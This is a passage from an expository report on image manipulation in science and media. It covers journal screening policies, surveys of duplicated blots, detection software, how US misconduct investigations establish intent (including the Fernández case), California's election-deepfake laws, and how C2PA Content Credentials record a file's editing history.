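| A fault with an obvious remedy, such as a missing line between spliced lanes | A corrected figure | The journal publishes it |
| An edit that might have changed the finding, where the original data support the conclusions | The original data, then a remade figure | The journal publishes it |
| An edit that did change the finding | The original data | The journal revokes its acceptance if four editors agree |
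| A doubtful figure for which the author has no original data | The original data | The journal may revoke its acceptance |

The four are the managing editor, the academic editor who handled the paper, a senior editor and the editor-in-chief. The Council of Science Editors advises journals to keep the first enquiry confidential and to assure authors that only the presentation of their data is in question. It also suggests telling them that moving a picture from PowerPoint to Photoshop can produce irregularities that look like editing.

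A case at another journal shows why the original data matter. In Nature in 2005, Helen Pearson described a paper on cell death that Shigemi Matsuyama's laboratory had published in Nature Cell Biology two years earlier. A colleague enlarged some of the blots and saw straight lines beside certain bands. Motoshi Sawada, the first author, had cut a band from one place on a blot and pasted it into another, and had used the same bands in two figures. He said that one of the changes was a mistake and that he had made the others for clarity, thinking this was acceptable. He and Matsuyama went back to the original data and produced corrected figures that supported the same conclusions, and the journal printed them.

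Under the Journal of Cell Biology's procedure, Sawada would have remade his figures before publication. The Associated Press dropped Narciso Contreras for an edit that changed less than Sawada's did. The journal's rule on features is as rigid as the agency's, but its editors consider the effect of an edit before they decide on the consequence, so a bright-line rule does not have to punish everyone alike. The editors can do this because they can compare the figure with the original data and print an accurate version. An agency can also restore an original frame, but it still has to trust the same photographer to work alone on later assignments.

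### Whether the editors ask about intent

The Biologist reported that the journal's editors "do not investigate intent". The written procedure supports this for decisions about publication. It divides edits into "inappropriate manipulation", which breaks the guidelines but doesn't affect how readers interpret the data, and "fraudulent manipulation", which does affect their interpretation. The Council of Science Editors says that "fraud" here means falsified or fabricated image data, without the legal criterion of intent.

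The journal's terms are unfortunate because they suggest intent but depend on whether an edit affects the paper's conclusions. Deleting a band that turns out to matter is "fraudulent" manipulation even if the author sincerely took it for a stain, while an edit meant to deceive readers about a detail with no bearing on the conclusions is merely "inappropriate". Ira Mellman, then the journal's editor, told a reporter that in 1% of cases "we find authors have engaged in fraud" (Taipei Times, 2006). Most readers would take that as an accusation of dishonesty, though the editors had established only that the pictures were wrong in ways that affected the conclusions.

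Under the journal's present policy, editors may retract a published paper for "intentional or unintentional misrepresentation", and retractions are not meant to punish authors.

But intent has always played some part in the journal's checks. Its early guidance to authors treated an edit as more serious if it deliberately changed the interpretation of the data. Pearson wrote that the journal informed authors' institutions in the rare cases where it suspected misconduct. According to a later account by the Council of Science Editors, it did not report a case if the head of the laboratory took responsibility and said that the group had taken steps to prevent a repeat. Under the present policy, the editors may contact the institution while deciding whether to revoke acceptance. Leaving motives to the institution is sensible, since editors can compare two files but can't search a laboratory's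 computers or interview its staff. University and government investigators can do both, and they have to decide about intent before they find misconduct.

An effect-based test can let a dishonest author through. In 2005 Science published a paper, later retracted as fraudulent, in which the South Korean researcher Woo Suk Hwang and his colleagues claimed to have made stem cells from individual patients. Rossner (2007), in *Hwang case review committee misses the mark*, adjusted the tonal range of four pictures that supposedly showed four different cell lines and found that two were identical. He thought his own staff would have caught this and asked for the data, but he conceded that his journal might still have published the paper if the authors had falsely blamed a clerical error. An editor who accepts a replacement picture has to trust the author about what it shows.

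### How many papers fail

Rossner and his colleagues gave similar figures for years. In 2005, Pearson reported Rossner's estimate that roughly 20% of accepted papers had at least one illustration that broke the guidelines, and in 2006 the Taipei Times reported 25%. The journal revoked acceptance of about 1% of these accepted papers. Rossner told The Biologist that the share with signs of serious fraud stayed at almost exactly 1% from 2002 to 2013.

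Young reports that by 2008 the editors had identified 250 papers with questionable figures and rejected 25 of them because the alterations affected the interpretation. That is one in ten, whereas 1% out of 25% is one in 25. Young may have counted only the papers that raised serious questions and left out those that needed only a dividing line, but he doesn't say so in his article.

On either count, most of the edits that broke the rules did not affect the papers' conclusions. If the journal had rejected papers for every breach, it would have turned away about a quarter of those it accepted, nearly all of them with sound findings. More discouragingly, the rate of serious cases stayed at 1%. Ten years of published rules and routine checks don't seem to have reduced it, perhaps because the people responsible already knew they were breaking the rules.

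### Bik's survey of published papers

The journal's rates come from papers that its staff stopped or corrected before publication. To find out how many faulty images get into print, Bik, Casadevall and Fang checked the images in 20,621 papers by eye for *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016). The papers all contained the term "Western blot" and appeared between 1995 and 2014 in 40 journals from 14 publishers. About two-fifths came from PLoS One, a large open-access journal.

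The researchers searched only for images, or parts of images, that appeared more than once while supposedly showing different things. They found such duplication in 782 papers, or 3.8%. The rate was below 2% until 2002, rose to 3.6% in 2003 and stayed close to or above 4% afterwards. They suggested that it rose because editing software had made mistakes and manipulation easier, and because authors had begun to prepare their own figures without a professional photographer. Low resolution may also have hidden some duplicates in the older papers.

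They sorted the 782 papers into three categories, placing each paper according to its most serious problem.

| Category | What the figure contains | Papers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple duplication | The same panel twice, under different descriptions | 230 (29.4%) | Often an honest mistake, such as inserting the wrong file |
| Duplication with repositioning | Overlapping images, one of them shifted, rotated or reversed | 356 (45.5%) | Somewhat more likely to be misconduct |
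| Duplication with alteration | Copied bands, lanes or cells within an image, or patches that cover something | 196 (25.1%) | Somewhat more likely to be misconduct |

These categories can help show intent because they take different numbers of steps. An author can insert the same file twice by clicking on the wrong name, and the result would look the same if she had done it on purpose. Rotating the copy takes another action, which makes the duplicate harder to notice. Copying a single band into an empty lane takes several actions and creates a result that nobody observed. When an editor of The Journal of Clinical Investigation examined one suspicious blot in 2005, she found the same bands over and over, some of them flipped, and concluded that somebody had manipulated the data to support the paper's claims.

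Bik and colleagues estimate that "at least half" of the problem papers show signs of deliberate manipulation, although the two more suspicious categories together contain 71% of them. The caution is reasonable, because repositioning can be innocent. A researcher who photographs a slide, moves it slightly and photographs it again has two overlapping pictures of the same cells. If she then saves one in the wrong folder, it can end up in the paper as a picture of a different experiment. The researchers say they could not definitively determine anyone's intent. They also checked 2,425 other papers by the first and last authors listed on 559 of the problem papers and found duplications in 11.1%, almost three times the original rate. That suggests the duplications stem from how some laboratories work rather than from isolated slips, but either carelessness or dishonesty would explain the pattern.

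The rate varied among journals from 0.3% in the Journal of Cell Biology to 12.4% in the International Journal of Oncology. The researchers took the low rate as a sign that screening works. It probably does, though journals with higher impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite them, also tended to have fewer problems. Some authors may send doubtful figures to journals that don't check, as happened with at least one paper after the Journal of Cell Biology revoked its acceptance. If so, screening improves the literature as a whole less than it improves the journal.

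The survey also used a narrower definition than the journal does. Bik and colleagues did not count unmarked joins between lanes, or patches that seemed to cover a stain where no band of interest would appear, because neither necessarily misrepresents the data. The journal would have required a new figure for either, so its 25% and the survey's 3.8% are not directly comparable.

Later studies mostly found more image problems. Bucci (2018), in *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature*, ran software on 1,364 randomly chosen open-access papers, had experts verify the results, and found suspected manipulation in 5.7%. Of the 299 papers with gel images, 65 (21.7%) had a suspicious one. His software was good at finding cloned bands, which the eye can easily miss. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, published in 2025, found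 image-related problems in 40% of the animal studies it reviewed on a type of bleeding around the brain. These rates depend heavily on the field and on what each team counts as a problem, so they don't show a trend.

### Software that finds duplicates

Checking every figure by eye is slow, and few journals did it in the 2000s. More now use software. The Science journals announced in January 2024 that they would run a program called Proofig on revised manuscripts, according to the University of Iowa's *Image Integrity Guidelines for trainees and faculty* (2024).

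*ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes a year in which the American Society for Microbiology ran the program Imagetwin on accepted papers at its 15 journals. The software compares images with one another and with a database of published ones. An image specialist checked each match, then overlaid the two pictures in Photoshop, using a setting that turns identical areas black. Only matches that remained after all three stages went to the ethics staff, who asked the authors for an explanation and, if necessary, the original data.

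Of 2,627 papers, 410 raised concerns. Duplication accounted for 248, unacknowledged joins for 125 and uneven enhancement for 37. Most authors corrected the figure or explained in the legend that they had used a control image twice. Twelve cases went to the editors. They asked for new experiments in three, accepted data from replicate experiments in another three, and revoked acceptance in six because the authors had no satisfactory explanation or could not supply the original data. Those six papers were 0.23% of the total, a smaller share than at the Journal of Cell Biology.

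The society divides the 248 papers by 6,416 accepted manuscripts to get a duplication rate of 3.9%, and concludes that the problem has not grown since Bik's survey. Dividing by the 2,627 manuscripts that the pilot screened gives 9.4%. That is arguably the fairer comparison, because Bik and colleagues looked only at papers likely to contain blots, although the software also searches earlier publications and they did not.

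Chaturvedi and colleagues say that most of the problems were unintentional, such as placeholder images left in figures, mislabelled folders, or controls reused by authors who didn't know they had to say so. Bik, by contrast, estimated that at least half of the problem papers showed signs of deliberate manipulation. The society relied partly on the authors' own explanations, and an author who had cheated would also call it an accident. Bik's team had only the pictures, in which an accident can look deliberate. The society could correct the figures without deciding whether the problems were intentional. Fixing a problem before publication took its staff an average of 1.5 hours, compared with up to ten hours afterwards.

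### AI-generated figures

The Journal of Cell Biology allows authors to use AI, but they must state in the methods section which parts of an article they generated with it, which tool and version they used, and how they used it. They remain accountable for the content, and any use of AI must comply with the existing policy on image manipulation. An AI-generated band therefore breaks the same rule as a band copied in Photoshop, because both introduce a feature that the experiment did not produce. An AI-drawn diagram of a cell would be acceptable if disclosed.

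Other publishers have restricted the use of generative AI itself. In June 2023 Nature announced that it would not publish photographs, videos or illustrations created wholly or partly with generative AI, except in articles about AI. That year the Science journals began requiring authors to get the editors' explicit permission to use AI-generated images. Elsevier, which publishes Cell, told authors not to create or alter figures with generative AI unless the AI was part of the research method. Its list of forbidden alterations closely follows the Journal of Cell Biology's rule on features.

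For images that serve as data, these bans add little to the older rules, which already forbid inventing results by any means. They mainly affect illustrations. Readers don't take a drawing of a cell membrane for an experimental result, so a disclosed AI version is unlikely to mislead them about the evidence, though it may contain mistakes. A ban spares editors from separating illustrations from data and avoids copyright disputes, but it also excludes some harmless pictures. Some new guidelines still don't single out AI. *The IMAGE Statement*, a 2026 proposal for clinical images, asks authors to apply adjustments uniformly and not to alter the scientific content.

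Enforcement is harder under either approach. Screening staff look for copied bands, repeated patterns and breaks in the background, and the Imagetwin software checks for matching pixels. A model can generate a whole blot in which every band has its own shape and the background is continuous, leaving nothing to match. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that tools for detecting AI-generated or AI-modified images are not yet consistently reliable.

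Original data offer a better check, but the Journal of Cell Biology requests them only when a figure looks wrong or its resolution is too low to screen, so a convincing fake would give staff no reason to ask. World Press Photo avoids this weakness by requiring original files from everyone who reaches the later stages of its contest, and journals could do the same. In 2005 Nature Cell Biology was already encouraging authors to submit their unedited gels for publication alongside the finished figures. A forger could generate those too, but would need a full set of scans that agreed with one another and with the paper, which is much more work than faking one figure.

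## How research-misconduct investigations decide intent

When journal editors suspect fraud, they can leave it to the author's university to determine motive. In the United States, the university must look into the allegation if the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, funded the research. The Office of Research Integrity, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, then reviews the university's findings and can propose barring the researcher from federal funding. Under 42 CFR Part 93, the university and the office must prove the researcher's state of mind as well as the alteration.

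### What the investigators have to prove

Under the regulation, falsification means manipulating research materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, such that the research record does not accurately represent the research. This part of the rule depends on the effect of the change, so it makes no difference whether the researcher retouched a blot by hand or generated it with AI.

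An inaccurate record is not enough for a finding of misconduct. 42 C.F.R. § 93.103 also requires that the researcher departed significantly from the accepted practices of her research community, that she acted "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly", and that the allegation is proven by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely true than not. HHS or the university carries the burden of proof, which is much lower than in criminal cases. Honest errors and differences of opinion are not misconduct, and whoever decides the case must consider any credible evidence of them.

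HHS published the present text in September 2024 to replace a 2005 version. It took effect on 1 January 2025, but universities did not have to follow it until 1 January 2026, according to *The Final Rule on Research Misconduct Regulations*, a guide by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. They had until 30 April 2026 to send ORI their revised procedures. The 2005 version named the same three states of mind but did not define them. The table gives the new definitions and applies them to the researcher whose blot had an unwelcome faint band. Its definition of recklessness is the one quoted in Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*.

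| State of mind | Definition in the 2024 rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionally | Acting with the aim of carrying out the act | She erases the band |
| Knowingly | Acting with awareness of the act | She publishes the figure, aware that a colleague has erased the band |
| Recklessly | Acting with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism | A colleague warns her that the figure may not match the scan, and she submits it without looking |
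| Honest error | None | She inserts the wrong file and does not notice |

HHS had also proposed a definition of honest error, according to its *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). The final rule has none, judging by the list of definitions in Hinckley Allen's *Redline of Revisions to the PHS Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which compares the new text with the old.

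The definitions of "intentionally" and "knowingly" do not mention deception. Suppose a researcher erases a stray band because she believes it is dirt. She meant to erase it but not to mislead anyone. Whether she acted intentionally depends on whether "the act" is erasing the band or falsifying the record, and the definitions leave that open. The Journal of Cell Biology avoids the problem by forbidding the erasure whatever she believed, but a university that might end her career can't do the same.

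### A case from allegation to ruling

Ariel Fernández, an Argentine chemist who worked at Rice University from 2006 to 2011, denies committing misconduct. Because he contested ORI's findings, the HHS Departmental Appeals Board published a detailed account of the evidence in *Office of Research Integrity, DAB CR6690* (2025).

| Stage | Dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | May 2009 | A graduate student reported copied images to the head of his department |
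| Inquiry | May to September 2009 | Rice secured computers and emails and notified Fernández |
| Investigation | September 2009 to June 2010 | Three professors interviewed six people and wrote a 92-page report |
| ORI's review | June 2010 to November 2022 | ORI examined the evidence again and charged Fernández |
| Appeal | December 2022 to May 2025 | An administrative law judge at HHS recommended upholding the charges |

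The student, Abhinav Tiwari, was revising a manuscript about combining cancer drugs to reduce their side effects. Fernández, a theoretician who did no experiments himself, had given him a PowerPoint file of results. Tiwari noticed that somebody had pasted one image over another. He moved the top image and found a different one underneath that did not support the paper's hypothesis. He wrote to Fernández, who assured him that the results were legitimate and told him to go ahead with the submission. Tiwari then checked the other figures and found that many came from other groups' published papers on unrelated experiments.

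Rice began securing the data on Fernández's computers around 19 May, almost two weeks before it sent him a letter about the allegations. Its staff copied the hard drives and kept collecting emails until the following April. Journal editors, by contrast, write to the author first, which gives someone who has cheated time to prepare an answer.

The three professors, two from Rice and one from the University of Houston, made fifteen findings against Fernández, twelve of them about images. One concerned a blot that tracked a protein's level over time, in which somebody had copied the 32-hour band and pasted it over the 38-hour band, hiding a much higher level. In other figures, somebody had relabelled bands from published papers, or cropped and rotated another group's photograph of fluorescent cells.

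### How the investigators inferred intent

The alterations were some evidence of intent, because selecting the wrong file would not cover a contradictory band. Bik and colleagues had also treated repositioned and altered duplicates as more likely signs of misconduct than simple ones. But the investigators could not tell from the images who had altered them, so they relied on four other kinds of evidence.

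Computer files and emails were probably the strongest evidence. Fernández blamed Tiwari for the false data, but the emails showed that Fernández had supplied data to Tiwari. The Office of Research Integrity also found files on Fernández's hard drive, and emails to his collaborators, indicating that he had provided false data for several other papers.

A repeated pattern supported the same conclusion. ORI concluded that nobody had made six chemical compounds that Fernández had described in eleven papers, and that the supporting text and data came from publications about similar compounds. He was the only author common to all eleven. ORI did not believe that his co-authors had each independently invented results by the same method and with the same mistakes.

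His explanations kept changing. He sometimes claimed responsibility for making one compound and later said he knew nothing about how it was made. He then said that scientists at the drug company Eli Lilly had made it as a favour, but he couldn't remember their names. He gave the panel some contacts at the company but threatened to sue for defamation if it told them he was under investigation, so the panel did not contact them.

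He also never produced the original data. He said a confidentiality agreement with Lilly prevented him, but the agreement was between Lilly and Rice, and Rice's research integrity officer said it allowed him to disclose the information to the university.

These last two kinds of evidence are weaker than the first two, because a careless supervisor who had trusted somebody else's results might also panic, change his story and have no data to show. The Rice panel went further and reasoned that Fernández confessed to another kind of misconduct when he blamed Tiwari, because he was responsible for what his group published. Failing to supervise a student is a fault, but it is not falsification. The panel did not need this argument, because it reached most of its conclusions from documents and used the interviews mainly to connect events and understand motives. It found "repeated, deliberate acts"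 intended to deceive reviewers and readers, with no sign of error or negligence, and it thought the evidence would have met a considerably higher standard of proof.

### The outcome and the time it took

Retraction Watch (2026), a website that reports on withdrawn papers and misconduct, has a copy of the settlement that Rice and Fernández signed in 2010. Rice paid Fernández $240,000, he agreed to leave in 2011, and Rice ended its proceedings without formal findings or sanctions. Rice had already sent its report to ORI, which remained free to act.

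ORI charged him more than twelve years after receiving the report. ORI's 137-page letter contained ten findings covering twelve published papers, four unpublished manuscripts, a presentation and three grant applications. In May 2025 the judge, Margaret Brakebusch, recommended a fifteen-year ban from federal funding. That is severe, since about 65% of ORI's cases end in a three-year ban or period of supervision.

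Brakebusch held no hearing because she found no genuine dispute about the facts. Several of Fernández's witnesses were sure the data had come from Lilly, but none could say which scientist had supplied them or when. Fernández says Tiwari and Rice conspired against him, and that ORI revived the case because he had published a paper in 2021 arguing that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a laboratory. He showed Retraction Watch an email in which an NIH researcher apparently threatened to revive the case, but the website could not verify the email. L. Ridgway Scott, a mathematician and computer scientist who wrote two of the disputed papers with him, called ORI's analysis poor.

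In setting the penalty, the judge inferred from Fernández's "continued defiance" that his defence was untrustworthy, and that this justified a long ban. That reasoning is open to question. An innocent researcher would also keep denying the charge, so denial alone is very weak evidence. The emails and files supported the finding without his denials.

The ruling came sixteen years after Tiwari's report. In March 2026, Retraction Watch found that ORI had still not announced a finding, though ORI's *Case Summary* now records one.

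Few cases get this far. ORI usually publishes about ten findings a year, and with two weeks of 2025 left it had published only two, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025). Even allowing for research that ORI has no authority over, that is very few compared with the hundreds of suspicious papers that Bik and colleagues found in 40 journals. A standard that requires proof of intent reaches only a small fraction of the people who might have broken it.

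### Cases where the evidence was disputed

Investigators with full access to a laboratory may still fail to prove misconduct. A committee at St. Jude, a research hospital in Memphis, examined six allegations against Philippe Bois. It found that he had intentionally falsified or fabricated figures in two published articles, but the evidence on the other four allegations was insufficient or did not support a finding. ORI charged him over two figures in 2010, nearly three years after receiving the committee's report. A judge at HHS ruled for ORI in 2011, but a federal court reversed that ruling the next year, according to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's Fernández decision.

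Other researchers have lost in court. In 2011 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld a seven-year ban on Scott Brodie, a pathologist who had challenged HHS's misconduct finding.

Sometimes the parties agree that an alteration was deliberate and dispute only who made it. ORI's *Falsification and Forgery* describes a researcher named Sauer, who admitted that the images in his papers and grant applications were knowingly and intentionally falsified. He claimed that an activist opposed to gene technology had falsified them to discredit the field. His evidence was an uncorroborated declaration, supposedly by somebody involved, and the judge ruled against him. The images would have looked the same whoever had falsified them, so only outside evidence could settle the question. This is also true of manipulated photographs online, but an investigator there may have only an anonymous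 account to go on.

### Fraud, carelessness and recklessness

Editors work with much less evidence than investigators. In July 2021 the Journal of Clinical Investigation (JCI) and its sister journal JCI Insight began running the Proofig software on every manuscript before full acceptance. *Data we can trust* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports that the JCI's rejections for image problems then rose from 1% to 3% of papers that had otherwise passed review. The JCI rejected 13 papers for this reason in a year, and JCI Insight rejected seven. Peer reviewers had noticed an image problem in only one of the manuscripts that the journals rejected or authors withdrew.

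The four editors write that they have to "arbitrate the author's intent" and invite authors to explain each duplication. They often can't tell fraud from carelessness. They also doubt that cheating explains every case, since a paper may now have eight to ten main figures, up to twenty supplementary ones and ten or more authors. But they reserve the right to reject a paper in either case, because an author who presents some data inaccurately gives them reason to doubt the rest. The Associated Press reasoned similarly about Narciso Contreras's other photographs. An editor can act on this doubt without resolving it when deciding whether to publish a paper, but not when deciding whether to punish someone.

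The regulation also lets investigators find misconduct when someone acted recklessly, a standard between fraud and carelessness. This standard works well when there is a record of a warning. Even if other people had produced the images, as Fernández said, Tiwari had told him that one image covered another, and he had told Tiwari to submit the manuscript. Unless he had good reason to think the results were sound, that looks like indifference to a known risk. ORI could therefore have found misconduct over that manuscript without deciding who pasted the image.

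ORI found that Fernández had acted "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly", and used that wording for all ten findings. A finding worded this way is easier to prove, but it doesn't distinguish a forger from a supervisor who ignored a warning. ORI can be more precise, as when it found in a notice that Chen-Yeh Ke, a former postdoctoral fellow at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, had falsified or fabricated Western blot images "intentionally and knowingly".

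Recklessness is less help to the JCI's editors. The rule requires a known risk, so they would still have to work out what an author knew, and a duplicated panel does not show whether anyone had warned her of the risk. Miura and Nørrelykke (2021), who analyse images at research facilities, show in *Reproducible image handling and analysis* how a figure can go wrong innocently. They took a picture of two cell nuclei, one dimmer than the other, and applied the same automatic contrast function to each nucleus separately, which made the two about equally bright. A researcher who did this to compare a treated cell with an untreated one could erase a real difference, and if she did not know how the function worked, she would not be reckless under the federal definition.

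Miura and Nørrelykke would call it misconduct if a researcher unknowingly misused a contrast function and published the wrong result. They define misconduct as publishing scientifically wrong results, whether by accident or on purpose, and compare the accidental kind to driving on worn-out tyres without realising it. Their definition removes the need to establish motive, and it rightly treats wrong results as a danger to other researchers. But most people hear "misconduct" as an accusation, and this researcher would get the same label as someone who had forged a blot. Miura and Nørrelykke recommend training and full publication of each processing step, which suit someone who didn't know better.

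Ignorance of the rules may be fairly common. *Image fraud in nuclear medicine research* (Kwee, Pavel and Kwee, 2025) reports a survey of 284 authors, 13.7% of whom admitted to falsifying medical images in the previous five years. The most common form was choosing unrepresentative images to support a conclusion. When asked why researchers falsify images, 82 of the 282 who answered chose unawareness of ethical boundaries as one reason. The 13.7% is a rough figure, because only 10% of the authors invited took part and the survey also counted reusing an image without permission. Still, researchers who do not know where the boundary lies cannot be indifferent to the risk of crossing it.

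A warning can make an author aware of a problem she might otherwise have missed. The JCI requires every author to state at submission that the work is scientifically accurate, but such a general statement hardly proves that she knew of a problem with a particular figure. If the editors query a duplicated panel and she sends back another duplicate without checking it, it is much easier to show that she was reckless. The same reasoning could apply to someone who keeps sharing a fake photograph after learning that it is probably fake.

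### California's election-deepfake laws

Researchers belong to a profession with accepted practices, and they cannot defend a false blot as satire. The public has agreed to no such code, and California ran into this problem when it tried to write a deception standard for election material. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 17 September 2024. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, AB 2839 prohibited knowingly distributing certain "materially deceptive" election content with malice, and AB 2655 would have made large platforms block similar content. Christopher Kohls, who had used an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of her campaign, sued the same day. Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked AB 2839 in October 2024, and in August 2025 he permanently barred the state from enforcing it against Kohls and the other plaintiffs. In *Kohls v.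 Bonta* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, he accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections. But he found that the law discriminated by subject, viewpoint and speaker, and that the state had less restrictive options, such as fact-checking or a ban limited to falsehoods about when and how to vote. He held that intent to deceive was not enough to justify the law, because the US Constitution protects even some knowing lies. He also found the test of likely harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects" too vague, since the state's own lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris video, and wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that he struck down AB 2655 on a separate ground, that federal law shields platforms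 from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and the plaintiffs' brief of March 2026 defends the ruling on AB 2655, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page kept by Kohls's lawyers. Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge ruled that Montana's election-deepfake law also violated the First Amendment.

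## Content Credentials: a signed record of how a file was made

Judging by intent requires evidence about a person, which is why the case against Ariel Fernández depended on his emails and hard drive. Content Credentials don't require such evidence because they record only what cameras and software did to a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard, which draws on two older projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and the BBC and Microsoft's Project Origin, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to support the standard. Adobe's editing software and several image generators now attach credentials too. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reports that the coalition has more than 500 members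 and 6,000 affiliates.

### How software writes and checks a credential

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file's data. The same data always give the same hash, and changing even one pixel gives a different one. To make a digital signature, the signer uses a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the signed data. A certificate links the public key to a company, program or camera.

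C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, sets out how a camera or editing program puts these together:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which camera took the picture or whether somebody used AI.
2. It hashes the picture and records the hash as another assertion. This binds the record to that picture, so nobody can move it to a different one unnoticed.
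3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with its secret key.
4. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a manifest, and usually stores the manifest inside the file. "Content Credential" is the everyday name for a manifest.
5. When somebody makes a significant change, such as exporting an edited version, the editing program adds a new manifest that refers to the previous one.

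A verifier, such as a website where people upload pictures, performs three tests. It checks the signature, which is invalid if anybody has altered the signed record. It checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on a trust list maintained by C2PA. It also hashes the picture again and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. If somebody has repainted a face without adding a new manifest, the hashes won't match.

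### One photograph from camera to publication

Suppose a photographer takes the protest picture with a camera that supports the standard. A newspaper's picture desk crops it, and another editor later uses generative fill to remove a bystander from the lower left corner.

| Step | What the software adds to the file | What a later viewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The photographer takes the picture | A "created" action, a source type for something a device captured, details of the camera, a thumbnail and a hash | Which camera signed the picture |
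| The picture desk crops it | An "opened" action that names the camera's file as the parent, an action for the crop and a new hash | That somebody cropped the picture |
| The editor removes the bystander | An "opened" action that names the cropped file as the parent, an "edited" action with the time, the program and a source type for AI changes, the position of the altered corner and a new hash | That somebody used AI on that corner, when, and with which program |

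The file now contains three manifests. A verifier has only the final version of the picture, so it can compare the picture only with the hash in the newest manifest, though it can also check that nobody has tampered with the older ones. To see what stood in the corner, a viewer must rely on a thumbnail or ask the newspaper for the original, as World Press Photo does with its finalists.

The actions assertion records the file's editing history. Its first entry must be "created" for a new file or "opened" for an existing one. An action can also include a digital source type, a term from a list kept by the IPTC, a news industry standards body. C2PA's July 2026 white paper, *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content*, explains which terms apply to AI. One term covers a picture generated entirely by a model, another covers a photograph that a model has corrected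 or added to, and another covers a person's own edits.

In the white paper's example of an AI edit, which resembles the newspaper's, somebody uses AI to remove a tree from the background of a photograph. The program records the edited region as a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high and notes that a tree used to be there. A website could then draw a box around that area. C2PA recommends recording the region but does not require it, because some tools don't work within clear boundaries. If an AI editor regenerates the whole image, an accurate region would be the entire frame.

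A separate AI-disclosure assertion describes the model. The signer must give the model's type, and may add its name and the degree of human oversight, for example that a person guided it with prompts. Software can also store the prompt itself, which is the closest the record comes to showing intent. A viewer who reads "remove the police officer" knows what the editor asked for but not why, and an editor with something to hide is unlikely to publish the prompt. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information and advises developers to get consent from the people who wrote them.

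### Why the standard does not judge an edit

According to C2PA's guiding principles, the standard should let people disclose whatever they wish about how they made and changed a file, in a form that others can verify. The principles also rule out "value judgments" about whether the resulting data are good or bad. A verifier tests only whether the record belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering. Leaving out value judgments makes sense for a standard that both advertisers and news agencies use, because advertisements routinely include edits that would get a news photographer fired.

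A valid credential therefore answers some questions about the protest picture and leaves others open.

| Question | What a viewer can learn from a valid credential |
|---|---|
| Has anybody changed the picture since the last signature? | No, apart from any parts of the file that the hash leaves out |
| Who signed it? | The signer named in the certificate, unless somebody has misused the key |
| Did anybody use AI on it? | Only what the signing software recorded |
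| Did the photographer stage the scene? | Nothing |
| Is the caption true? | Nothing directly, though a recorded time and place may contradict it |
| Did the edit matter? | Where the edit was, if the software recorded it, but not whether it mattered |
| Why did the editor make it? | Nothing, except what a stored prompt might suggest |

If the photographer in the flooded kitchen asks the woman to start bailing again, his camera will sign the picture exactly as it would have if she had never stopped. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) states more generally that a signature cannot reveal events nobody recorded or establish that the scene itself is true.

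Even so, the specification calls a change "editorial" if it alters the content's intent or meaning, and treats resizing and re-encoding as non-editorial. Software can't reliably detect a change in meaning, so people have to decide in advance whether each operation counts as editorial, as World Press Photo did for the removal of sensor dust.

An accurate record can help someone deceive. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a study by a Microsoft team, describes an attacker who takes a genuine photograph and makes a trivial change with generative fill. The software correctly records the use of AI. If a platform then reduces that record to an "AI" label, a real event looks invented. An editor who removes a dust spot for neatness leaves the same record as an attacker who removes it to discredit the picture.

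The team proposes showing viewers where the edit was and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original. Each viewer then has to judge whether the edit mattered, using the record of how the file was made as evidence. A letter-rating scheme from May 2025 is easier to read than a manifest, but neither shows why a file was altered.

### Missing credentials

Content Credentials are voluntary and easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't preserve them, and C2PA acknowledges in its guidance for developers that social media platforms commonly remove or corrupt metadata when they change an image's size or quality. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with a digital marker to eight large platforms, and all eight stripped the marker, according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube added a warning, which it placed in the video's description, where few viewers would see it.

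A later audit found more labels but large differences between platforms. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

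This is partly because platforms look for different signals. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, which dates the audit to March 2026, reports that Pinterest picked up OpenAI's C2PA data but not Google's. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own generator, which stores the IPTC source type elsewhere in the file, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Generator makers seem to be further ahead than the platforms. The test files for *Drowning in AI Slop* that came from CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway all carried C2PA data.

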